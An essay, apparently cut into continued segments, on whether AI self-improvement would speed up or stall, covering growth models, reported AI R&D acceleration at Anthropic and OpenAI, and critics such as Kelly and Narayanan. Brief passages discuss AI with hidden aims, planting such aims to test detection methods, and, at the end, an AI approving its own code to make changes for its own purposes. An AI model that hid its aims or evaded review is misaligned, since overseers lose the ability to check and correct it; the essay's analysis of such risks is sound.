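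Leaving a problem to a future superintelligence is sometimes harmless. Chalmers hopes that if the problem of consciousness is too hard for humans, "our superintelligent descendants may be able to get somewhere with it". His case for superintelligence doesn't rely on their success, and nobody suffers much if the problem waits. He also noted the temptation to guess what those descendants will conclude. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan had imagined superintelligent beings whose philosophy mixed Wittgenstein and Buddhism, the views Shanahan found most congenial. Chalmers joked that, by the same reasoning, they would certainly be dualists like himself.

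Leaving a problem to a future AI is circular when people must solve that problem to build the AI, or to build it safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky ran into this difficulty. According to Thorstad, he founded the Singularity Institute as a young man to bring the singularity about sooner, and declared that reaching it as fast as possible was "the Interim Meaning of Life" because it promised to cure so many of the world's ills. He later became one of the best-known people warning against building a superintelligence. It might cure diseases after it arrives, but if it arrives with the wrong aims, it will not help correct them.

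Some AI companies nevertheless plan to use AI for this very purpose. In 2023 OpenAI announced that it would try to build an automated researcher of roughly human level to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It would then run many copies, and use them to align a superintelligence. The company broke up the team within a year, but the idea has remained popular. Critics see a circle in it:

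1. People do not know how to make a very capable AI trustworthy.
2. They plan to ask a very capable AI how to do it.
3. They can rely on its answer only if it is trustworthy.
4. So they need the method before they can use the plan that is supposed to provide it.

This is like trusting a plumber because the plumber promises to be honest. Of all the alleged circles, it comes closest to being a real one. The reasoning would be circular if the AI's own assurance were the only reason to accept its method.

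The plan can avoid circularity in two ways. The AI that does the research can be much weaker than the one it helps to control, and weak enough for people to supervise. People can also check the work. They can verify each step of a proof without trusting its author, and they can test a method for detecting hidden aims by planting such an aim in a model and seeing whether the method finds it. To the extent that either approach works, the plan is a loop like the compiler's, where each stage relies on an earlier one that people had reason to trust.

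Neither is secure. No program can check an AI's future behavior the way Lean can check a proof, and a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose unnoticed in training. Yampolskiy warns that small errors in a self-improving system could build up like mutations, each too slight to detect, until later versions misjudge their own successors. An AI that does alignment research might pass on a subtle fault in the same way.

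Timing is another problem. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat cleverer than people that would stop anyone from building a more powerful one until the risks were better understood. Chalmers objected that a safe machine is harder to build than an ordinary one of the same ability. By the time the nanny is finished, somebody else will probably have built an ordinary machine one level more capable. The same could happen to an automated alignment researcher if companies use equally capable systems to speed up the rest of AI research without waiting for the alignment results.

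## Whether self-improvement would speed up or stall

Whether self-improvement speeds up or stalls depends on how fast improvements become harder to find, compared with how fast the improver gets better at finding them. A compiler that translates its own source code gets faster once and then stops improving, whereas I. J. Good expected his machines to keep improving until they far surpassed people. Researchers can in principle measure both rates, and for some technologies they have.

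### Bostrom's formula and a model of research

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom put the problem into one formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If a system does its own design work, optimization power rises as the system improves, and whether self-improvement speeds up or stalls depends on recalcitrance.

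If optimization power is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, which may not be very fast. As Thorstad points out, intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that each gain makes the next one easier. In his example, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

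Economists who study growth use a model of research that separates the two effects more clearly. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work a developer can get out of a fixed set of chips, and let *R* be the amount of research effort. The growth rate of *A*, its proportional increase per year, is

*k* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β).

The constant *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once the software is four times as good, the same team improves it at half the percentage rate.

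Now let the AI do the research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, so suppose that *R* rises in step with *A*. Putting *A* in place of *R* and multiplying the growth rate by *A* gives the amount by which *A* rises each year:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^(1 + λ − β).

The growth rate therefore increases only if λ is greater than β. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the software keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. Bostrom's falling recalcitrance corresponds to a β of 0, and constant recalcitrance to a β of 1. In his proportionality thesis, David Chalmers claims that more intelligence always brings proportionately more design ability, which in effect means that β does not exceed λ.

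The table starts from *A* = 1 with *k* = 0.7 a year, which would at first double the software in about a year.

| Exponent of *A* | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (λ exceeds β by 0.5) | 2.4 | 11 | No value, since *A* becomes infinite after about 2.9 years |
| 1 (λ equals β) | 2.0 | 4.1 | About 1,100 |
| 0.5 (β exceeds λ by 0.5) | 1.8 | 2.9 | About 20 |

In the top row the solution is *A* = 1/(1 − 0.35*t*)², which becomes infinite when *t* reaches 1/0.35, or about 2.9 years. No real software becomes infinitely good, so some limit that the model leaves out would slow the growth before then.

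After one year the three cases are still close together, and ordinary measurement errors could easily hide the difference. Even in the bottom row, software gets twenty times as much out of the same chips within a decade, which could still transform a great deal of work. So showing that β exceeds λ would refute the intelligence explosion, but not the expectation of much more capable AI.

### Why Thorstad expects growth to fade

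Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that growth in machine intelligence would keep accelerating. He first argues that it would be extraordinary for growth to accelerate until machines were as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Anyone who predicts this therefore needs extraordinary evidence, and a few suggestive trends are not enough.

One of his examples is a 1960 model of world population. Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to the historical figures and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive. The curve had fitted the past well, but people later began having smaller families, which no one could have predicted from the old data. The example is a good reason to distrust any curve that ends in infinity. It is a weaker objection to a forecast of two or three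 years of acceleration, since population growth did accelerate for a long time before it slowed.

Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but crop yields grew more slowly. He adds that an AI would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves, whoever is working on them.

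The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that between 1971 and 2014 the industry kept up this pace only by increasing its research effort eighteen-fold, because the productivity of chip research fell by the same factor.

The growth model suggests that this is weaker evidence for a stall than it sounds. In those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled a little over four times. Growth stayed roughly constant, so four doublings of effort must have offset the slowing effect of 21 doublings of *A*, which makes λ about five times β. Ideas did get harder to find, but slowly enough that progress would have accelerated if better chips had supplied research effort in proportion to their transistors.

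Thorstad also uses the chip figures against Bostrom, who had supported falling recalcitrance by supposing that capacity doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad is right that effort was not constant, since it rose eighteen-fold. But the number of transistors on a chip rose about three million-fold, so the effort needed to add one more transistor still fell by a factor of more than 100,000, and the correction hardly affects Bostrom's argument. Thorstad's other criticism, that a chip with three million times as many transistors is not three million times as intelligent, is much more damaging.

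He develops this into a separate objection, that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. If an AI's research ability follows the same pattern, *R* will rise far more slowly than *A*, and even a small β will eventually outweigh the growth in *R*.

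The chess result is weaker than it looks, because chess ratings are already on a logarithmic scale. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so when ratings rise linearly, the odds grow exponentially. *R* can also keep up with *A* without any gain in intelligence. If developers halve the computing power an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. The outcome then depends more on λ, because a thousand copies of a mediocre researcher may achieve little more than ten copies would.

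Thorstad's remaining two reasons are physical limits and bottlenecks. Dense chips overheat, factories cost billions, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across. Such limits guarantee that growth will eventually end, but they do not rule out that it would accelerate first. Nobody knows how much better software could get on existing chips.

### The slowest part of the work

Bottlenecks are a more immediate problem, because a single one can slow the whole process. If a share *s* of some work cannot go any faster, and everything else goes *f* times as fast, the work as a whole speeds up by

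1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*f*).

Suppose a tenth of the work cannot be sped up. Doing the rest ten times as fast makes the whole 5.3 times as fast, and doing it a hundred times as fast raises that to 9.2. The total speed-up never reaches tenfold, however clever the AI becomes. In the growth model, *R* then stops rising with *A*, and β gradually slows progress.

A tenfold gain would still fit ten years of research into one, so this limit gives people little reason to worry less about the next decade. The limit also depends on the work keeping the same form, but researchers waiting for a slow experiment can often run a smaller one or work on a problem that needs no experiment.

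Computing power is the most likely bottleneck in AI research. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person still has to wait for a training run to finish. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined whether AI could keep speeding up research on its own software without any new chips. They called this a software intelligence explosion and considered it a real possibility. But a growing number of AI researchers would have to share the same machines. Suppose λ is 1 when researchers and computing power increase together, but only 0.5 when the number of researchers increases alone. If β is 0.6, fixing the supply of chips lowers the exponent from 1.4 to 0.9, which turns an explosion into a gradual slowdown.

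Better software partly makes up for this. When developers halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, they can run twice as many experiments at that quality on the same chips. But the most informative experiments may be the largest ones, which will not need less computing power if researchers keep making them bigger.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many algorithmic improvements help very little in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. In his invented example, a network design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at one scale and four times as efficient at a scale 100,000 times larger. Someone who credits the whole fourfold gain to software will overestimate how fast software would have improved if computing power had stayed the same. Davidson accepts that this counts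 against a software intelligence explosion, but he thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure their software progress every few months, and computing power changes little in that time. This is partly a guess about what companies do in private, and he asks them to publish the data that would test it.

Some indirect evidence suggests that computing power is scarcer than people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If the researchers valued the agents equally in both answers, losing 30% of the computing power would hurt them about as much as losing 40% of their colleagues. Answers about hypothetical trades are weak evidence, but they fit the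 view that adding AI researchers would help less without more chips.

### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

Faster progress does not by itself show that AI is improving AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index combining many tests rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change came around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looks at four measures and finds an acceleration in three. The exception was a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. So people can nearly double the pace of progress with a new method, at least on tasks that suit it.

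In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was contributing to the company's AI development. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figures included three unreleased models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

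Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.) The speed-up began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. Early in 2026 Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, but by August it was doing about a quarter, with people supervising. A hiring spree or one big discovery might have started the speed-up, but METR doubted that either could explain why it had lasted.

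Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Toby Ord read the published scores differently because one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he put the speed-up at about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic had left in, not the main evidence.

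Rodriguez gives other reasons for caution. Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with rivals' models, so the company may partly have been catching up. The tests also use tasks that are easy to grade, and messier work may not have sped up as much. Still, the result surprised people who had expected little. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies the risks of advanced AI, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

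Employees' own estimates are far higher than METR's. Those using Anthropic's most capable internal model said that on average it made them about twelve times as productive. Both figures could be right. If AI sped up half the work twelvefold and didn't speed up the other half, the work as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. But people may also be poor judges of their own productivity, and METR (2026) had urged caution about such estimates in July.

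Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company admits that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. According to the summary in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR concluded from the eightfold figure that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents had more than doubled what an individual researcher could do.

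OpenAI reports that agents can complete more research tasks without people than before, but their success varies greatly with the type of work. Between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents could complete on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. This unevenness produces bottlenecks, because the slow tasks take up a growing share of the time as the others get faster.

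Ramez Naam, one of the critics who made both of the old complaints about the singularity, uses OpenAI's data to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the length of task that agents complete with 80% reliability inside OpenAI with the length that *AI 2027* and extrapolations from METR's tests would predict. From June to October the real figure grew much more slowly than those predictions. Naam blames the tests, which have to use tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. This is a strong objection to predicting a date from test scores, but it is weaker evidence of a stall, since agents doubled their success rate on the shorter research tasks in seven months.

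METR saw no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would stop the acceleration within twelve months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic also redacted that part of the analysis.

### OpenAI's seven-fold acceleration

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different kind of evidence, about pretraining. This is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers measure the model's errors on text it has not seen and call the result the loss, or log-perplexity. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 2.1 tokens.

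*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a loss on OpenAI's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. When a model reached about 0.76, it began solving open problems in mathematics one after another. Pachocki thinks a similar "avalanche" of discoveries about pretraining itself is conceivable as soon as 2027, because researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years.

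If Pachocki is right, there are still plenty of simple ideas that people have overlooked. That would make Thorstad's objection less pressing for a while but would not remove it, because an AI could use up those ideas very quickly.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

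In a footnote, OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only a smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models. We therefore can't conclude that AI made pretraining research seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests how the acceleration might have happened. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then solved the problem and released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving at once. With plenty of unused computing power available, larger training runs could follow quickly. On this account, the steep line since February mostly reflects delayed human work, and the slower progress before it makes the contrast look greater. The suggestion is unproven, but it is consistent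 with OpenAI's explanation, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham wanted more data.

The measurements may also be flawed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which could affect the comparison, and that the test set was small. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

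A larger problem is that loss misses much of what makes a model useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. He compared several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored only 137.

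So AI kept improving from 2023 to 2025, even though the line was nearly flat. Pretraining had slowed, but developers worked around that bottleneck with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Loss could also understate progress in future. Some of any text is impossible to predict, so loss has a floor, though nobody knows where it is. As models approach it, loss will fall more slowly even if their capabilities are growing just as fast.

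### Telling a jump from an explosion

Even if METR's figure of 1.9 is exactly right, we can't tell from it whether λ exceeds β. When AI first takes over a large share of research, *R* jumps and progress speeds up in every version of the model, but the versions differ in what happens afterwards.

In a pessimistic case, λ is 0.5 and β is 1. If AI multiplies research effort by four, the pace of progress immediately doubles. If effort then keeps rising in proportion to *A*, progress falls back to its original pace by the time the software is four times as good. In an optimistic case, λ is 1 and β is 0.5. AI then only has to double research effort to double the pace, and if effort again keeps rising in proportion to *A*, progress reaches four times its original pace by the time the software is four times as good.

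With the earlier starting pace of *k* = 0.7, the fourfold improvement takes about nine months in the optimistic case and seventeen in the pessimistic one. If these invented numbers are roughly right, the difference should show up within a year or two of the first jump, which began at Anthropic in October 2025. To use the test, outsiders would also need to know how much the company's staff and computing power had grown, because more of either can keep progress accelerating even when β exceeds λ.

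## Whether intelligence alone could do the work

Even if the optimistic case is right, and AI that does its own research soon becomes far more capable than any person, Kevin Kelly expects in *Thinkism* that not much would happen the next day. He grants more than most sceptics do, since he sees nothing in the universe or in human minds that would stop people from building a machine as clever as themselves, and probably a cleverer one. He thinks it could well appear by 2045 or long before. He doubts how much a superintelligence could quickly achieve whenever it arrives, so his argument doesn't depend on its being distant.

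### Experiments take time

Kelly criticizes a scenario, which he quotes from believers in the singularity, in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours. In a few more hours it works out how to design proteins, and it emails rush orders to laboratories that make them. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins, which assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced devices.

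Kelly calls this thinkism and objects that it confuses intelligence with work. Nobody could find out how a cell ages by reading everything scientists have published and thinking hard about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Someone has to do the experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years, however clever their designer. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider.

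One reply is that an AI could run its experiments on a simulated cell. Kelly answered in 2017 that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out. Scientists then have to check it against the real thing, and that check can go only as fast as the original process. A simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body.

He is right about complete simulations, but scientists seldom need them. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead with a model that leaves out nearly everything about the Moon except how it moves. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without tracking its atoms as it folds. But nobody yet knows how much a model of a cell can safely leave out, and finding out takes experiments.

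Kelly also applied his objection to the intelligence explosion. He saw no evidence that an AI could invent a smarter one just by thinking, without data and trial and error. AI research does need both, but most of its experiments are training runs. These require many chips, but nobody has to wait for cells to grow, and an AI agent can start the runs and read the results without a laboratory technician.

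### Specialists and simulations

The computer scientist Nick Szabo, best known for early designs for digital money, raised two further objections on his blog, one of them economic. Modern economies depend on extreme specialisation, and computers have taken over human abilities one at a time, from arithmetic to accounting and typesetting. Szabo expected this to continue. Even if a generally intelligent machine were possible, he thought, specialised machines would easily beat it in the market. Kelly similarly compares a general AI to a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none very well.

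Szabo's other objection, about learning, drew on his work with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate designs, score them and make new candidates from the best. To score an electronic circuit, the program has to simulate it. If the simulation leaves out something important, the program will find circuits that work only in the simulation. Szabo noted that John Koza, a pioneer of these methods, had made roughly twenty useful inventions with them in about twenty years, largely in parts of electronics that are easy to simulate. He therefore expected much greater progress in fields that computers can simulate well than in others.

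That prediction has held up well. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a proof checker can check every step exactly, which makes it better than any simulation. AI has advanced furthest in mathematics and programming, while robots, which must handle real objects, are still poor at housework. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) notes that AI's major gains came more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on laboratory work.

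However, Szabo was wrong to think that a store of human knowledge such as Wikipedia was almost meaningless to a computer. Language models have learned a great deal from that kind of material.

His economic argument has also fared badly. Millions of people use one model to write letters, fix code and ask about their health, partly because they don't have to learn a new tool for each task. A general machine doesn't have to beat specialised ones, because it can use them, as an engineer uses a calculator.

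### Amodei accepts the limits

The best answer to Kelly comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has worked as a biologist and agrees with much of what Kelly says. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days. He uses the same example as Kelly, and doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better without more data, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

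Amodei proposes asking how much a particular task benefits from extra intelligence, and how soon. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence", by analogy with an air force that has too few planes and so gains little by hiring more pilots. Besides slow experiments and missing data, the limits he lists are physical laws, human laws and habits, and systems too chaotic to predict. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days.

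Yet he guesses that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. By "powerful AI" he means millions of copies of a system that is cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as CRISPR, which edits genes. With many more talented researchers, he thinks, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or slow experiments. Some could also have come much earlier. For example, biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes in general.

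The history of CRISPR is good evidence that valuable ideas can go unnoticed for decades. But the right connection is easy to pick out afterwards. In 1990 there may have been hundreds of equally plausible ideas that only laboratory experiments could have ruled out. The same scientists may also keep succeeding because their first success brought them money and good students. So a tenfold speed-up is possible, but Amodei's evidence for that figure is thin.

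His answer to the problem of slow experiments is more convincing. Suppose a project needs eight rounds of experiments, one after another. Each round takes three months, and scientists then spend nine months analysing the results, planning the next round and finding the money for it. The project takes eight years. An AI that did all the analysis and planning instantly, with the money already in place, would cut this to two years. If it also chose its experiments so well that four rounds were enough, the project would take one year. No AI could finish it in a week, but copies of the AI could direct a hundred such projects at once if someone provided a hundred laboratories.

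This explains why Amodei's essay says he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, even though the average pace over ten years would be the same. Only a few rounds of slow experiments can be run in sequence in one year, compared with many in ten.

Clinical trials are the most familiar delay in medicine. Amodei blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works four times as well can show its benefit with about a sixteenth as many. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. But a large benefit does not make rare side effects easier to find, and a one-year trial cannot show that a drug is safe to take for twenty years.

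Kelly's point is hardest to avoid for ageing. Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years, but he admits in a footnote that people might not know by then that it had. He hopes for biomarkers, measurements that would quickly show whether a treatment was slowing ageing, but researchers would first have to prove that a biomarker predicts a longer life. Blood samples stored decades ago could help, since researchers already know how long many of the donors lived, but the samples would not show how people respond to a new treatment.

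### What the protein tests found

In November 2026, an OpenAI experiment came close to testing the first half of the scenario that Kelly mocked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes a general-purpose model designing new proteins, a job scientists usually give to specialised biology models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), researchers gave GPT-6.2 the structures of five target proteins and marked where a small new protein should attach to each. GPT-6.2 wrote code to generate suitable shapes. A specialised model proposed amino acid sequences that would fold into those shapes, and others helped choose which designs to make.

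OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, then tested 322 designs, and 35 (about 11%) bound to their targets. Eighteen of those bound to the easiest target, IL-17A, but only one to the hardest, TrkA.

These results support both sides. Nobody knew which 35 designs would bind until the laboratory had tested them, as Kelly would expect. But the 287 failures did not take 287 times as long as a single failure, because a laboratory can test many designs together. If each target received an equal share of the designs, the success rates were about 28% for IL-17A and 1.6% for TrkA. At those rates, a laboratory would need to test about seven designs for IL-17A, and nearly 150 for TrkA, to have a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. Testing the larger batch need not take much longer.

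Binding is also only an early step. A useful drug has to reach the right tissue, last long enough to work and avoid harming the rest of the body. A design that looks good on a computer may do none of these things. OpenAI acknowledged when describing an earlier protein model that tests run only on computers are often of limited value.

The experiment complicates Szabo's argument about specialists. In one set of computer tests, 43.7% of the designs from OpenAI's newest internal model met the criteria, compared with 27.8% for the specialised model RFdiffusion. But GPT-6.2's designs scored slightly below RFdiffusion's, and the original RFdiffusion study reported higher success rates in the laboratory, though the two studies may have filtered their designs differently. OpenAI's models were also clearly weak at predicting complete protein structures. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research,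 said that key stages still need specialised systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. The general model and the specialised ones did the work together, a possibility Szabo leaves out by treating them as competitors.

### Slow organisations

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI will take decades to transform the economy because people and organisations change slowly. Researchers first invent a method, such as the language model, then companies build products with it, and then people decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that something different limits how fast each stage can go. *Prospect* mentions two of their examples: hospital systems for predicting sepsis that often failed in real use, and self-driving cars, which took far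 longer than expected because so many unusual things happen on roads.

They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. In the interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk objected that anything on the scale of electricity still seems "pretty abnormal". The word matters less than the forecast. Narayanan repeated in the interview that he expects the effects to take "decades, not months or years".

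Software is a demanding test of this forecast, because AI is very good at programming and faces few regulations there. AI coding tools have spread fast. ITPro's *AI coding is taking off in the US* reports a study in *Science* which found that the share of American code written with AI rose from 5% in 2022 to 29% at the end of 2024. UA.News' *Study* describes research by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard on more than 700 software companies, 95% of which had adopted AI coding agents by March 2026.

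AI coding tools have increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes an analysis of over 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School, which found that agents working alongside a programmer increased lines written by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and releases by 20%. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports that researchers at the same universities, using data on more than 500,000 developers, found that the gap between code and releases widens as the tools become more autonomous.

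Chen and Stratton found a similar pattern inside companies. After the companies adopted agents, programmers and agents together produced 30% more lines of code, but the rate at which teams finished tasks and major features showed no statistically significant rise. The tasks had not become larger or more complex, so that can't explain the result. The delay was in review. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the average time from proposing a change to accepting it rose from about seven days to ten and a half. Reviewers also asked for corrections nearly twice as often.

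In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (June 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor compare software development to a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that works for its users. They argue that AI compresses only the middle layer, and that better models alone will not remove the other two.

The evidence supports them about the present, but less clearly about the coming decades. Unlike the growth rate of a cell culture, code review is a process companies can change. AI agents wrote only 23% of the review comments in Chen and Stratton's data, and Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to shrink if AI's code gets good enough to need less checking. Their data also end in March 2026, before the strongest current models came out. Deciding what customers want may remain a bottleneck for longer, because it depends on what other people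 know and prefer.

In their latest statement, Narayanan and Kapoor are more interested in removing bottlenecks than in pointing them out. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organisation, STABL, to study how AI's abilities come to affect society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) complain that people often stop after observing that clinical trials are slow. The three want to go on to ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by testing more on computers.

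Kapoor and colleagues also link to Amodei's essay as an example of a view that often ignores such bottlenecks. That is unfair, because the essay discusses at length how to speed up clinical trials. They and Amodei disagree about how quickly the obstacles can be overcome. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of them within a few years, while Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace to depend mostly on how fast institutions change.

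They add that AI is improving much faster at tasks with a clear right answer than at open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. In their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they call this early evidence from two case studies. If the evidence holds up, Kelly's objection has some force even in computer science, because judging which question is worth asking can also take a long time.

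The objection applies to tasks whose answer depends on something nobody has yet observed, and to tasks that can't go ahead until people agree to them. Developing a drug fits both descriptions. The objection is weak where a computer can both produce an answer and check it, as with a proof. Most jobs include some tasks the objection applies to and some it doesn't, so AI can transform part of a job long before it transforms the result.

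### Harm has fewer bottlenecks

Kelly ended his essay by telling readers they could relax, because thinkism doesn't work. This is reasonable advice for anyone who feared the world would become unrecognisable overnight. But a superintelligence could still be dangerous, because many of the things that slow down useful work don't slow down harm.

Breaking into computers is the clearest case, because it requires no experiments with cells or particle colliders, and an attacker learns almost at once whether an attempt has worked. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, because the model can find unknown flaws in software and develop ways to exploit them. Without its usual safeguards, Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%.

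Slow organisations make this worse, because the slowness that delays the benefits of AI also delays the defences against it. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers, and each has a 99.5% chance of having received the latest security update. If those chances are independent, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one computer lacks the update, and an attacker may need only one.

Other delays exist because people want to prevent harm. A drug company runs trials to avoid poisoning its customers, but someone who wanted to poison people could skip them. Amodei includes human laws and customs among the limits on AI, but adds that only an AI with the right aims would want to respect them. He sees no conflict between expecting limits and fearing disaster. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he raises "civilizational concerns" about the same level of AI whose benefits he had expected to take years.

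Companies could also speed up the useful work by removing safeguards. The quickest way to shorten the queue for code review is to let AI approve its own code. That would get more software to users, but it would also remove a chance for a person to notice a dangerous fault or a change the AI had made for its own purposes.

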